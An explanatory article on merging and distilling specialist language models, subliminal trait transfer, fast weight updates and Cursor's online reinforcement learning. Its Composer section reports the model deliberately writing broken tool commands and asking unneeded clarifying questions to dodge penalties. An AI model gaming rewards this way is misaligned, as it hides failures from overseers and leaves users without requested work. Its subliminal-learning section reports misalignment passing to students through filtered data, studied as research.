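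Separate training let each team choose the methods that suited its subject. The programming specialist improved on its main benchmarks after an extra round of training on only the best examples. The maths specialist also got better at programming and at handling structured data. Training on example answers was the more efficient way to make the model safe, while training on pairs of answers helped stop it refusing harmless requests. The multilingual team trained several copies with different random seeds and gained slightly more by averaging them. Copies that specialised by training on short texts lost some of their ability to use long ones, but merging such a copy with its original model recovered much of this ability.

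Cohere merged the six specialists by taking a weighted average of their parameters, and chose each specialist's share by trial and error. More complicated methods brought no significant improvement. The shares add up to 1, so with equal shares the merged model would keep only one-sixth of a change that a single specialist had made.

Even so, the merged model scored only 1.8% lower than the specialists on average. Most measures stayed within 2.5% of the best specialist's score, and some improved. The model retained retrieval and general ability best and programming worst. Test scores don't fall in proportion to the share of a change that survives merging, and the specialists had probably learned many of the same things. A short round of further training with very small steps then raised many measures to the specialists' level or above.

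An average can hide large changes in individual skills. Cohere's results for the programming specialist and the finished model show this, although polishing as well as merging contributed to the differences:

| Programming test | Specialist | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Short programs, average of six languages | 77.5% | 76.2% |
| The same test, JavaScript only | 79.9% | 64.6% |
| The same test, Java only | 76.2% | 86.0% |
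| Translating COBOL, an old business language, into Python | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| Writing database queries (Spider) | 85.5% | 79.5% |
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 23.4% | 26.8% |

Human judges also noticed weaknesses in the merged model. In their comparisons of answers to programming questions, an early merged version beat OpenAI's GPT-4o only 30.0% of the time, counting ties as half a win. The polished model won 46.8% of the time.

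The six teams couldn't work entirely independently. Cohere looked for specialists that damaged the others' skills by trying merges that left one specialist out. Sometimes a small difference in style or formatting between the teams' training examples caused the damage. Cohere therefore added a little data from other subjects to each specialist's training, and concluded that consistency among the specialists mattered more than maximizing each one's score. The strongest maths specialist was sometimes not the best one to merge.

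### Returns from more specialists

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, tested how far merging can go. They used Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. From each they trained nine specialists, five in branches of mathematics and one each in physics, chemistry, biology and programming. They then merged the specialists in different combinations with four methods, which produced 10,866 merged models. Their formula for the average loss L with K specialists is

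L = L_floor + A / (K + b)

L_floor is the loss that merging approaches as the number of specialists grows, A sets the size of the possible gain, and b is a small correction. The gains shrink quickly as specialists are added. Merging five specialists typically achieved 85% of the improvement from going from one to nine, and merging six achieved 90%. With b = 1, the formula gives almost the same figures, 83% and 89%.

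The formula follows from averaging. All four methods divide a fixed total weight among the specialists, so each one's share shrinks as their number grows. The changes that the specialists have in common remain, while their individual differences partly cancel, and the loss these differences cause falls roughly as 1/K. In the paper's derivation, the floor depends on the average of the task vectors. Adding specialists brings the merged model closer to that average, so it improves at what they have in common but doesn't gain all of each one's special knowledge.

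The specialists in the main experiment had a lot in common, since most worked on mathematics or science and all learned from solutions written by the same model, DeepSeek-R1. But the formula also fitted a wider group of 16, which included specialists in Japanese, Korean and medicine. Ordinary test scores levelled off even sooner than the loss, at about three specialists in experiments with two Llama models.

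Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models are easier to merge. The better evidence for this is that A stayed about the same or shrank as the models grew, so merging a few specialists brought a larger model at least as close to its floor as a smaller one. With nine specialists, the average loss also fell from 0.739 for the smallest model to 0.430 for the one with 32 billion parameters, but this is weak evidence because a larger model would have a lower loss even without merging. Cohere's experience also suggests that large models tolerate merging well. At 111 billion parameters, big changes in the specialists' shares altered performance in a subject by only 2% to 3%.

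Once eight specialists were merged, the four methods differed by at most about 2% in the 32-billion-parameter model. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) found a bigger difference between methods when it merged up to twelve copies that had been fine-tuned independently. Adding scaled task vectors improved steadily with more copies and eventually beat both the original model and each individual copy, while TIES stayed close to the original model. Copies with unrelated training histories may be harder to combine than nine specialists trained by one recipe.

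### Learning from several teachers

A developer can also keep the specialists as teachers and distil them into one student. Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, did this with a model of 309 billion parameters, which it describes in the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). The company first trained a general model on example answers. It then trained specialists in subjects such as maths, programming and web search, most of them with reinforcement learning. In the last stage, the student writes its own answer to a question, and the specialist for that subject computes how probable it would have made each token. The training signal for a token is

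ln(p_teacher / p_student)

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the teacher gives it 0.4, the signal is ln 4, or about +1.39, and training makes the token more likely. If the probabilities are reversed, the signal is about −1.39 and training makes the token less likely. Xiaomi adds a reward for a good final result, so the student can also do better than its teachers.

Distillation could instead use text written by the teachers, but this has a drawback. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a similar method with twelve specialists, explains that a student trained only on its teachers' text gets no guidance on what to do after its own mistakes, which add up in a long task.

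Xiaomi reports results on twelve tests. In five of them, the best "teacher" was the student itself before this stage, so they don't measure what it learned from a specialist. The other seven do:

| Test | Student before | Best specialist | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| Competition maths (HMMT 2025) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
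| Fixing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Customer service with tools (Tau2-Bench) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| The same, telephone company (Tau2-Bench Telecom) | 92.7 | 95.0 | 95.3 |
| Finding obscure facts online (BrowseComp) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |

The student slightly surpassed the specialist on five tests. On SWE-bench Verified, it closed 5.6 points of its 6.4-point gap with the specialist, or 88%. On BrowseComp, it closed only 2.9 of 9.2 points, or 32%. On creative writing, one of the other five tests, it scored 3.9 points lower than its earlier version.

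DeepSeek used the same general approach for *DeepSeek-V4*, with more than ten teachers. It compared the student's and the teacher's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, because checking only the token the student chose takes less compute but gives a noisy estimate of how the student should change and often makes training unstable. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that a developer must still decide which teacher is relevant to a question, how much influence it should have, and what to do when teachers conflict. Choosing one teacher per question avoids direct contradictions, but training on different subjects still changes the same weights.

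### What each method keeps and costs

Xiaomi argues that merging often sacrifices some skills for others, while its own method preserves the best teacher's performance. However, its results compare the student with the teachers, not with a merged model. On the seven tests in the table, the student scored on average 1.3% lower than the best specialist in relative terms, not far from the 1.8% Command A lost after merging. The tests and models were different, so these figures don't show which method is better. Almost all of Xiaomi's loss came from BrowseComp, and on the other six tests the student was 0.5% ahead on average.

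Distillation probably keeps more of what a specialist has learned than weighted averaging does, because training can adjust all of the student's weights to match the teacher, while averaging can adjust only how much each specialist counts. Distillation also works when the teachers have different starting weights, as long as they divide text into the same tokens. But the student learns only what the teachers reveal in answering its practice questions, and it may pick up traits that nobody meant to teach.

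Merging takes very little computing. Combining six specialists takes six multiplications and about as many additions per weight, so the whole merge takes roughly as much arithmetic as a model of that size needs to process six tokens. Cohere tracked about 500 measures, and testing each candidate merge took much more computing than producing it.

In distillation, the student writes many answers, a teacher evaluates each one, and the training program updates the student. The Solar Open 2 developers send each answer to only one teacher, so adding teachers increases the storage needed but not the computing. Each of their twelve teachers has 250 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, one teacher takes up 500 gigabytes and all twelve take up 6 terabytes. The GPUs can't hold them all, so the system keeps the teachers in ordinary computer memory and loads them onto the GPUs one at a time.

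The two methods also work together. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) merges five specialists that process both images and text, then trains the merged model as a student, with the original specialists as its teachers. The student starts with part of every specialist's skill, so distillation only has to supply the rest. Developers can also repeat either process. Cohere trained its second set of specialists from the first merged model, and Xiaomi suggests turning the finished student into the next set of teachers.

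None of these projects combined more than 16 specialists, and most of the developers had planned from the start to combine them. Hinton's thousand students would be much harder to merge, because averaging their weights equally would nearly erase whatever only one of them had learned. Distillation could preserve more, but the developer would need practice questions that covered what each student had learned.

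## Traits that pass between models of one lineage through unrelated data

In distillation, a student can acquire a trait of its teacher that none of its training examples mention. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, instructed a language model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on those numbers, and the copy named the owl as its favourite animal far more often than before. The procedure has four steps:

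1. The researchers turn a model into a teacher by instructing or fine-tuning it to have some trait.
2. The teacher writes data for an unrelated task, such as lists of numbers ("285, 574, 384"), computer code or worked solutions to maths problems.
3. A filter removes anything that refers to the trait. For numbers, it removes every answer that isn't in a strict format.
4. The researchers fine-tune the original model on the remaining data, without the instruction, and ask it questions such as "What's your favorite animal?"

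Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release on the *Nature* version of the work, reports the size of the effect for GPT-4.1. Students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a teacher with no favourite. Both groups trained on numbers, so training on numbers can't by itself explain the difference.

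More worrying traits passed in the same way. The researchers had a misaligned teacher, one that tended to give harmful answers, write numbers, and they removed those with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining numbers also began to give harmful answers. In another test, they fine-tuned a teacher on insecure code, which made it misaligned, and had it write out its reasoning on maths problems. They kept only correct solutions with harmless reasoning, but the student still became misaligned, while students of well-behaved teachers did not.

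Cloud and colleagues found no traces of the traits in the data. They read many examples, had language models classify them, and put examples in a model's context to see whether it could detect the trait. Putting the numbers in a model's context also doesn't give it the preference, so the effect depends on a change to the weights.

"Preference" may be too strong a word for what some students acquired. In the LessWrong discussion of the post by Cloud and colleagues, a reader who had repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1 nano reported that the student also gave "owl" as its *least* favourite animal 1.05% of the time, while "owl" wasn't among the original model's 20 most likely answers. The student also chose "owl" more often when asked for any three-letter word. Training had apparently made the word itself more likely, in addition to any change in the model's preferences.

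The effect mostly failed between unrelated models. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student. Preferences also did not pass among GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, although all three divide text into the same tokens. They did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and Cloud and colleagues think this is likely because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. The failures suggest that the numbers have no general association with owls, since an unrelated model should have been able to learn one too.

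### A digit classifier that never saw a digit

Cloud and colleagues also produced the effect in a small image classifier. Kitkana and Arora repeated this experiment 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026). Their network takes an image of a handwritten digit and has 13 outputs, ten for the digits 0 to 9 and three that have no meaning. They trained the teacher on 50,000 labelled images, using only the ten digit outputs. The other three outputs also changed, because all 13 depend on the same hidden layers.

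The student began with the teacher's initial random weights. It learned to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs on 60,000 images of random noise. Its training included no digits, no labels and none of the teacher's digit outputs. It still classified an average of 55.3% of real digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing. Accuracy in individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

Kitkana and Arora compared two gradients at each step, one for matching the meaningless outputs and one for recognising digits. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, averaged only 0.0075 but was positive on 78% of the steps. When they removed the part of each step that helped with digits, the student matched the meaningless outputs as well as before, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10.1%. The student's ability to recognise digits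 had therefore come from a very slight bias repeated over about 300 steps.

### Why a shared starting point helps

A network with one hidden unit can show the mechanism. For an input x, the unit outputs wx. The network multiplies this by 2 to produce a useful output and by −3 to produce a meaningless one. These output weights stay fixed at their random starting values. The teacher and student both start with w = 1, and training on the useful task raises the teacher's w to 1.1.

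For a noise input of x = 0.5, the teacher's meaningless output is −1.65 and the student's is −1.5. The student takes a gradient step to reduce half the squared difference, with a learning rate of 0.1, and its weight changes by

0.1 × (−3 × 0.5)² × (1.1 − 1) = +0.0225

Because of the square, the weight moves towards the teacher's for any input other than zero, and the useful output improves too. If the student's starting weight for the meaningless output is +3 instead of −3, that output is 1.5 and its target is still −1.65. The same procedure then changes w by −0.47, away from the teacher's value.

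Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that extends this to networks of any size. If the student has the teacher's initial weights, one small enough gradient step towards the teacher's outputs, on any inputs at all, doesn't move it away from the teacher. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, set out the core of the argument. Let Δ be the change that one small training step made to the teacher's weights. Let J be the table that gives how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, and a gradient step that reduces this difference changes the student's weights by

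δ = η Jᵀ J Δ

where η is the learning rate and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. The dot product of the two changes is

Δ · δ = η |JΔ|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student's step is at worst at right angles to the teacher's. The teacher's step lowered the teacher's training loss, so the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged, as long as both steps are small. If someone had trained the teacher on the sentence "My favorite animal is the owl", a student that imitated the teacher's numbers would assign that sentence a higher probability, or at least the same one.

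The proof doesn't work for a student with different initial weights, because the difference between the teacher's and student's outputs is no longer JΔ. Most of that difference comes from their starting points rather than from what the teacher learned.

The theorem covers much less than the experiments. It assumes that the teacher and the student each take a single training step, and that the student matches the teacher's probabilities directly instead of learning from filtered text samples. It also allows the effect to be zero. One LessWrong reader objected that the theorem is therefore a poor explanation, because it is compatible with training on numbers leaving a model's opinion of owls almost unchanged. The researchers replied that ruling out movement in the wrong direction was informative, but agreed that the theorem alone would not have made them predict their results.

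How much passes depends on how much the outputs reveal about the teacher's change. Zhang and Chen first trained networks to recognise both digits and clothes, then made a teacher confuse trousers with sandals. They trained a student from the same checkpoint to match only the teacher's digit outputs on ordinary pictures of digits. In a very narrow network, the student acquired about 41% of the teacher's confusion. Wider networks passed on less, and two convolutional networks, a design common in image recognition, passed on almost nothing. Traits pass much more easily in the noise experiment. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) explain that noise activates all of a network's hidden features, while images of one kind activate only some, and that adding more meaningless outputs lets the student pick up more of the changes in the teacher's hidden layers.

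### How numbers can pass on a love of cats

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers a more specific account for language models. An instruction such as "You love cats" shifts a model's activations, the values its layers pass to one another, in roughly the same direction for any question. The researchers call this shift a steering vector because adding it to the activations makes a model behave as if it had received the instruction. The shift slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. Fine-tuning on those numbers gives the student a similar shift, which affects its answers about animals.

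Blank and colleagues tested this by removing the vector from the teacher's activations while keeping the instruction, and the teacher's numbers then passed on almost none of the preference. The numbers did pass it on when they added the vector and dropped the instruction. The vectors also predicted which preferences would not pass through numbers. Adding the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs to a Qwen model never made it name those animals, and none of the four preferences passed through numbers.

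This account also explains why preferences rarely pass between unrelated models. The same direction represents different things in each model, as unit 12 does in the two bird networks. When Blank and colleagues added the OLMo model's own vector for a trait to its activations, OLMo got worse at predicting numbers that Qwen had written with the same trait.

The link between cats and particular numbers seems to be an accident of each model's weights. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), researchers added random noise to all of a model's weight matrices and used the noisy version as both teacher and student. Preferences then passed from teacher to student considerably more strongly, whereas the noise should have weakened the link if it had a real meaning.

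### Models that share less than a checkpoint

Early failures to pass traits between different models suggested that subliminal learning might require a shared starting point. The theorem shows only that a shared start is enough to keep the student from moving in the wrong direction, so an unrelated student could still happen to move in the right one. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much two models need to share. They mainly used 160-million-parameter versions of Pythia, a family of small open models. Some versions had the same initial weights but read their training text in a different order, some had different initial weights and the same order, and some differed in both. The team had to retrain two models because released versions that were supposed to have different initial weights had the same ones.

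Researchers fine-tuned each teacher to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with a particular animal, then trained students on 10,000 of the teacher's filtered number lists. A student's score was the average probability it gave to the teacher's animal across 50 new sentences. Control students trained on numbers from the base model before fine-tuning.

Tang and colleagues tested thousands of combinations of settings. Many had little or no effect, so they counted exceedances, runs where the student gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did. The gains below are in percentage points over the matching control student.

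| Teacher and student | Runs that were exceedances | Median gain among exceedances | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

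Preferences can therefore pass without a shared lineage. Among the Pythia pairs that differed in both respects, the researchers observed 5,010 exceedances, while chance would produce more than 586 only one time in 20. But the effect is far weaker, and the medians overstate the typical effect because they leave out every run that failed to beat the controls, which was 81% of the runs for these pairs. The strongest results between different Pythia models also often came after very long training on numbers, which had damaged the students' general language ability.

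Sharing only the initial random weights was less useful in a second family, OLMo models with a billion parameters. The median gain among exceedances was 9.6 points for the same model, 2.1 for models that shared initial weights but had learned from different text, and 2.5 for models that shared neither. Descending from the same trained checkpoint seems to matter much more than starting a long training run from the same random weights. By the end of such a run, two models may have quite different internal connections.

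Tang and colleagues also found that the signal can be quite simple. They counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's lists, then made new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies, so their order was meaningless. These lists preserved between 40% and 92% of the effect in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling the numbers across lists greatly reduced the effect in GPT-4.1 nano, so the importance of order probably varies between models.

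Preferences cross between unrelated models more easily when the student gets more information. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), they can cross when the questions behind the training text cover a broad range of subjects. Tang and colleagues also tried giving the student the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, as DeepSeek did with its specialists. A preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, and pairs that shared a model had no consistent advantage.

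That signal is still somewhat related to the trait, because the teacher assigns a probability to the word "bear" at every position, even when the text contains no animals. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, removing animal names from the comparison sharply reduced the effect within one model. In a similar test from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to a larger one, removing the names almost eliminated the effect.

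### Does the effect depend on LoRA?

Most experiments with open language models have trained only a LoRA add-on. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect comes from this method. They varied the rank, which sets the size of the add-on, in models from the Qwen and Gemma families. A Qwen student whose teacher preferred wolves mentioned them in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect peaked at different ranks for other animals, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

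The effect also depended heavily on the system prompt, the hidden instruction at the start of the context. One group of Qwen students trained with a prompt that called the model ChatGPT. At rank 8, they mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers when tested with that prompt and in 0.9% when tested with Qwen's usual one. In students trained with the usual prompt, Nief and colleagues could restore most of the effect by switching on the add-on only at the word "Qwen". The students had apparently learned to show the preference in the context where they had seen the numbers.

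Blank and colleagues also found no subliminal learning when they trained all the weights or when they replaced Adam with plain gradient descent. In their LoRA runs, a few weights had very large gradients that obscured the small, consistent signal. Adam reduces this problem by adjusting the step size for each weight.

Neither LoRA nor Adam is necessary for a trait to pass between models. Tang and colleagues trained all the weights of their smallest Pythia model with plain gradient descent, and a preference still passed, although this took a much higher learning rate than Adam needs. The digit classifier is further evidence that LoRA isn't necessary, because Kitkana and Arora trained all of its weights, though they used Adam.

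The results of Nief and colleagues still matter in practice because their Qwen model is more like the models that companies deploy. It is more than 40 times as large as the smallest Pythia and has learned to follow instructions. Nobody in this dispute has shown a strong effect in such a model when all its weights are trained. It is unclear whether the original experiments with GPT-4.1 trained all the weights, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service changes them.

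### Preferences, skills and facts

Even preferences transfer imprecisely. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, compared how much a student's probability for each of 30 traits rose after training, relative to its starting value. A teacher whose favourite colour was emerald could raise "green" more than "emerald". In 75.3% of 900 tests with animals, colours, cities and other traits, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. Chance would give about 97%, so the student received some information about the right trait, but often only enough to identify the right group. Identifying one of 30 traits takes about 5 bits, which thousands of training examples often failed to convey.

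Some broader dispositions have also passed between models, as the misaligned students show, but not all do. Cloud and colleagues reported on LessWrong that they couldn't get "wealth seeking" to pass. They also said that a model trained on numbers generated by an owl-loving model might come to like other birds too.

In the digit classifier, a skill did pass to the student, which learned to recognise digits it had never seen, but the conditions were extremely favourable. In Zhang and Chen's version, the student became almost as accurate as its teacher by matching six meaningless outputs on 102,400 noise images. That gave it 614,400 output values from which to adjust about 100,000 weights, or about six per weight. Training a 7-billion-parameter language model on 10,000 lists of ten numbers provides only one number for every 70,000 weights. That is too little for the student to reconstruct its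 teacher, so it can at most pick up a simple change, such as a shift towards something the model already represents.

A LessWrong reader proposed testing whether facts pass this way by inventing a constant with a couple of hundred digits, teaching it to one model, and checking whether a student trained on that model's unrelated output could recite it. The reader expected this to fail, because fine-tuning on unrelated text might strengthen behaviour a model already has but not teach it anything new. Cloud and colleagues also thought that a long password was unlikely to pass. However, Zhao and Zhong cite a 2026 study by Behrens and Zdeborová in which distillation passed on information about examples that the teacher had memorised and the student had never seen. That result is a reason not to rule facts out, but it doesn't show that a language model can learn them from unrelated numbers. If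 an instance finds the cause of a fault in a factory, it will probably have to state the cause in the training text for other copies to learn it.

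## Sending new weights to running copies, and learning from their use

Suppose one copy of a model has found the cause of a factory fault, and a training program has used that copy's notes to change the model's weights. Every other running copy still has the old weights until the operator sends it the new ones. Sending them now takes between one and twenty seconds for the largest open models, but learning something worth sending takes much longer. Cursor, which makes programming software, uses its customers' reactions to train and release new versions several times a day, but most developers release new weights only every few months.

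### Updating a trillion weights in seconds

Developers have put a lot of work into fast weight transfers because reinforcement learning needs them so often. The copies that write the attempts should have the trainer's latest weights, and expensive GPUs may sit idle until those weights arrive. The simplest method is to save a checkpoint and have every copy load it from disk, but this is slow. LMSYS's *Fast Engine Recovery* reports that when a trillion-parameter model was started on eight GPUs, loading the weights from disk took about 495 of the 527 seconds.

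Moonshot AI publishes *checkpoint-engine* (2026), a program that updates copies while they stay in memory. It moves the new weights to the GPUs piece by piece and broadcasts each piece to all the copies, and each GPU keeps only the parts it needs. Moonshot says updating its trillion-parameter Kimi K2 model across thousands of GPUs takes about 20 seconds. In its published tests, the broadcast took little longer on 256 GPUs (16.0 seconds) than on 16 (14.4 seconds). A new copy can also get its weights from running copies without interrupting their work.

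Perplexity, an AI search company, has reported a much faster transfer in *fabric-lib* (Licker, Hu and colleagues, 2025). It sent Kimi K2's weights from 256 training GPUs to 128 serving GPUs in 1.3 seconds. Older systems collect the weights on one training GPU and broadcast them from there, so a single network connection limits the speed. Perplexity's program works out in advance which training GPU should send which weights to which serving GPU. At each update, all the training GPUs write directly into the serving GPUs' memory at the same time.

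Moving the data no longer slowed the update much. On one GPU that the team timed in detail, the update took 1.23 seconds. The GPU spent 0.52 seconds reassembling weights that the training software had split among several GPUs, and 0.36 seconds waiting for other GPUs. The transfer ran alongside this work and added at most 0.04 seconds.

The training GPUs held each weight in 16 bits and rounded it to 8 before sending it. The serving copies therefore matched one another but not the trainer's model. Most users would hardly notice the difference, but in reinforcement learning it adds to the gap between the probabilities that the sampler and the trainer compute.

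SGLang and vLLM, two widely used open-source programs, gained similar direct transfers in 2026. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) describes SGLang's, and Hao, Hegde and colleagues describe vLLM's in *Large-Scale Sharded Weight Transfer with Ray Direct Transport (RDT) in vLLM*. All the times below are for Kimi K2, but they are only roughly comparable because the programs start with the weights in different places.

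| Program | Weights sent as | GPUs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang, older broadcast | 8-bit | 256 training, 256 serving | 53.3 s |
| checkpoint-engine | 8-bit | 256 serving | 16.0 s |
| vLLM, direct transfer | 16-bit | 256 training, 128 serving | 7.5 s |
| SGLang, direct transfer | 8-bit | 256 training, 256 serving | 7.2 s |
| Perplexity | 8-bit | 256 training, 128 serving | 1.2–1.3 s |

The vLLM transfer sends all 16 bits of each weight and leaves any quantisation to the receiving program. It moved 7.9 terabytes, enough for four copies of about 2 terabytes each. Hao and colleagues estimate that this could take 1.25 seconds if network speed were the only limit. Their program sends one group of layers at a time to save memory, which raises the practical minimum to about 5 seconds. LMSYS found that direct transfer was no faster for a 9-billion-parameter model, which took 0.7 seconds to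 send by either method.

### Sending only the weights that changed

An operator can avoid most of the transfer, because a step of reinforcement learning leaves nearly all the 16-bit weights exactly as they were. Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* (2026) explains why. The usual 16-bit format for training, bf16, can represent only 128 values between one power of two and the next. It therefore rounds away any change to a weight w that is smaller than about

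|w| / 256

A typical weight in a language model is around 0.019, so a change has to reach about 0.00007 to move it to the next 16-bit value. At the low learning rates common in reinforcement learning, one step changes a weight by about 0.000003. The trainer keeps a more precise version of the weights, in which these small changes add up. It might take 25 steps in the same direction before a typical weight's 16-bit value changes and the new value has to be sent to the serving copies.

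*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) uses this to update copies without any loss. According to Hugging Face's account of its measurements, about 99% of the 16-bit weights didn't change between steps in models of up to 7 billion parameters, and the figure never fell below 98%. The approach also seems to work for much larger models. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports sending 60 to 101 times less data, again without loss, for models of 8 to 671 billion parameters.

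Hugging Face cites measurements by the company Fireworks on a trillion-parameter model. Its full weights took up 1,024 gibibytes, while the changes between neighbouring checkpoints took up only 20.3 gibibytes, or 2%. An operator can send changes of that size over an ordinary long-distance connection. When Cursor trained its Composer 2 model, the copies that attempted the training tasks ran in both the United States and Europe. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the trainer put a chain of compressed changes in shared online storage, and each group of machines downloaded them and rebuilt the current weights.

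Hugging Face tried this on a small scale, with a model of 0.6 billion parameters. The trainer uploaded 20 to 35 megabytes per step instead of 1.2 gigabytes. In one example, the whole update took 9.4 seconds, but the serving copy had to pause for only 1.1 seconds.

### Tab: 400 million requests a day

Cursor's Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit. It runs each time the user types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to more than 400 million requests a day. When it shows a suggestion, the user can press Tab to accept it or ignore it and carry on. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how the company uses these reactions to train the model.

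The training needs a reward for every outcome. In Jain's simplified version, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If the user will accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion with a 40% chance of success earns 0.15 on average, while showing one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. A model trained to maximise this reward will therefore show a suggestion only when its chance of success is above 25%. The actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and whether the model can go on to suggest edits elsewhere in the file.

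The trainer then changes the weights by

η × average of (reward × gradient of ln p_action)

where η is the learning rate and p_action is the probability that the model gave to what it did. As in other reinforcement learning, the actions should come from the current version of the model, so after each update Cursor releases the new version to users and collects their reactions to that. When Jain wrote, each round of release and collection took 1.5 to 2 hours.

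The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is relative to the old rate, users accepted about as many suggestions as before and rejected fewer. For example, if users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, the new model would make 79 in the same situations, and users would accept 38.4% of them, or about 30. Rejections would fall from 70 to 49. Tab had mainly learned when to show nothing, which is useful to a programmer but much narrower than learning to write better code.

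### Composer: five hours from use to release

Composer is Cursor's model for larger programming tasks, in which it reads files, runs commands and edits code. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how the company had extended the method to it:

1. Cursor's software records what users do with the current version's work and collects billions of tokens of these interactions.
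2. The company converts the users' reactions into rewards.
3. The trainer computes how to change all the weights.
4. The new version takes a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench, to check that it hasn't got worse at anything important.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases it and the cycle starts again.

The cycle takes about five hours. Developers normally train programming models in simulated environments, which can imitate a computer well but a user badly. Real use provides a real computer and a real user, but the feedback is noisy and Cursor needs large batches to see any progress.

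Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 by comparing versions on live users. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and waiting time fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. The figures also come from the company that sells the product.

Composer also learned two ways to raise its reward without doing better work. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which Composer had written an invalid tool command, and Composer began to write broken commands on purpose when it was likely to fail. If success scores 1 and failure −1, a task with a 20% chance of success scores −0.6 on average, while a discarded example carries no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting broken commands as failures.

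The other problem was harder to recognise, because it is often right to ask a question before making a risky change. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty by asking for clarification instead of writing code. Nothing in the reward discouraged this, and the share of answers that contained edits fell steeply. Engineers noticed the drop on their monitoring charts and changed the reward.

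Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, while real users complain when their work doesn't get done. Complaints only expose faults that users notice, however. Code that looks right and stays in the project for months would earn a good reward even if it contained a serious security flaw.

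### A physicist's objections

In the March 2026 OhmyNews essay, a physicist argues that Hinton's account gives the public a badly wrong idea of how AI works. The physicist objects especially to the word "exactly", which Hinton stresses in several interviews when he says that different copies do "exactly the same thing". Engineers silently add "almost", the physicist writes, but other people take the word literally and imagine copies in different data centres that learn on the spot and pass everything on at once.

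Copies can still average what they learn, even though rounding makes them answer differently. His stronger objection is that today's chatbots don't learn while people use them, because developers do nearly all the training before a release. Jain, who works in the industry, similarly says that most other companies train on fixed datasets or use paid raters.

The physicist also doubts that learning from use could work. Somebody would have to filter out jokes, mistakes and malicious messages, turn the rest into weight changes, and send these to every copy. He asked a chatbot how often a popular model receives a question, and it answered that one arrives every few tens of microseconds on average. He concludes that answering the questions takes so much computing that learning from them as well is practically impossible. He concedes that he may be reading too much into Hinton's words, and that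 they would be harmless in a discussion among experts.

Tab is a good test of this argument. It receives 400 million requests a day, or one every 216 microseconds, which is within about a factor of ten of the chatbot's estimate, and Cursor trains on the results. Tab's requests are much shorter than conversations, so the computing needed isn't comparable. But training can run on separate machines from those that answer users, and it can use only a sample. Cursor also avoids much of the filtering problem by looking at what people do with the code rather than trusting what they say about it.

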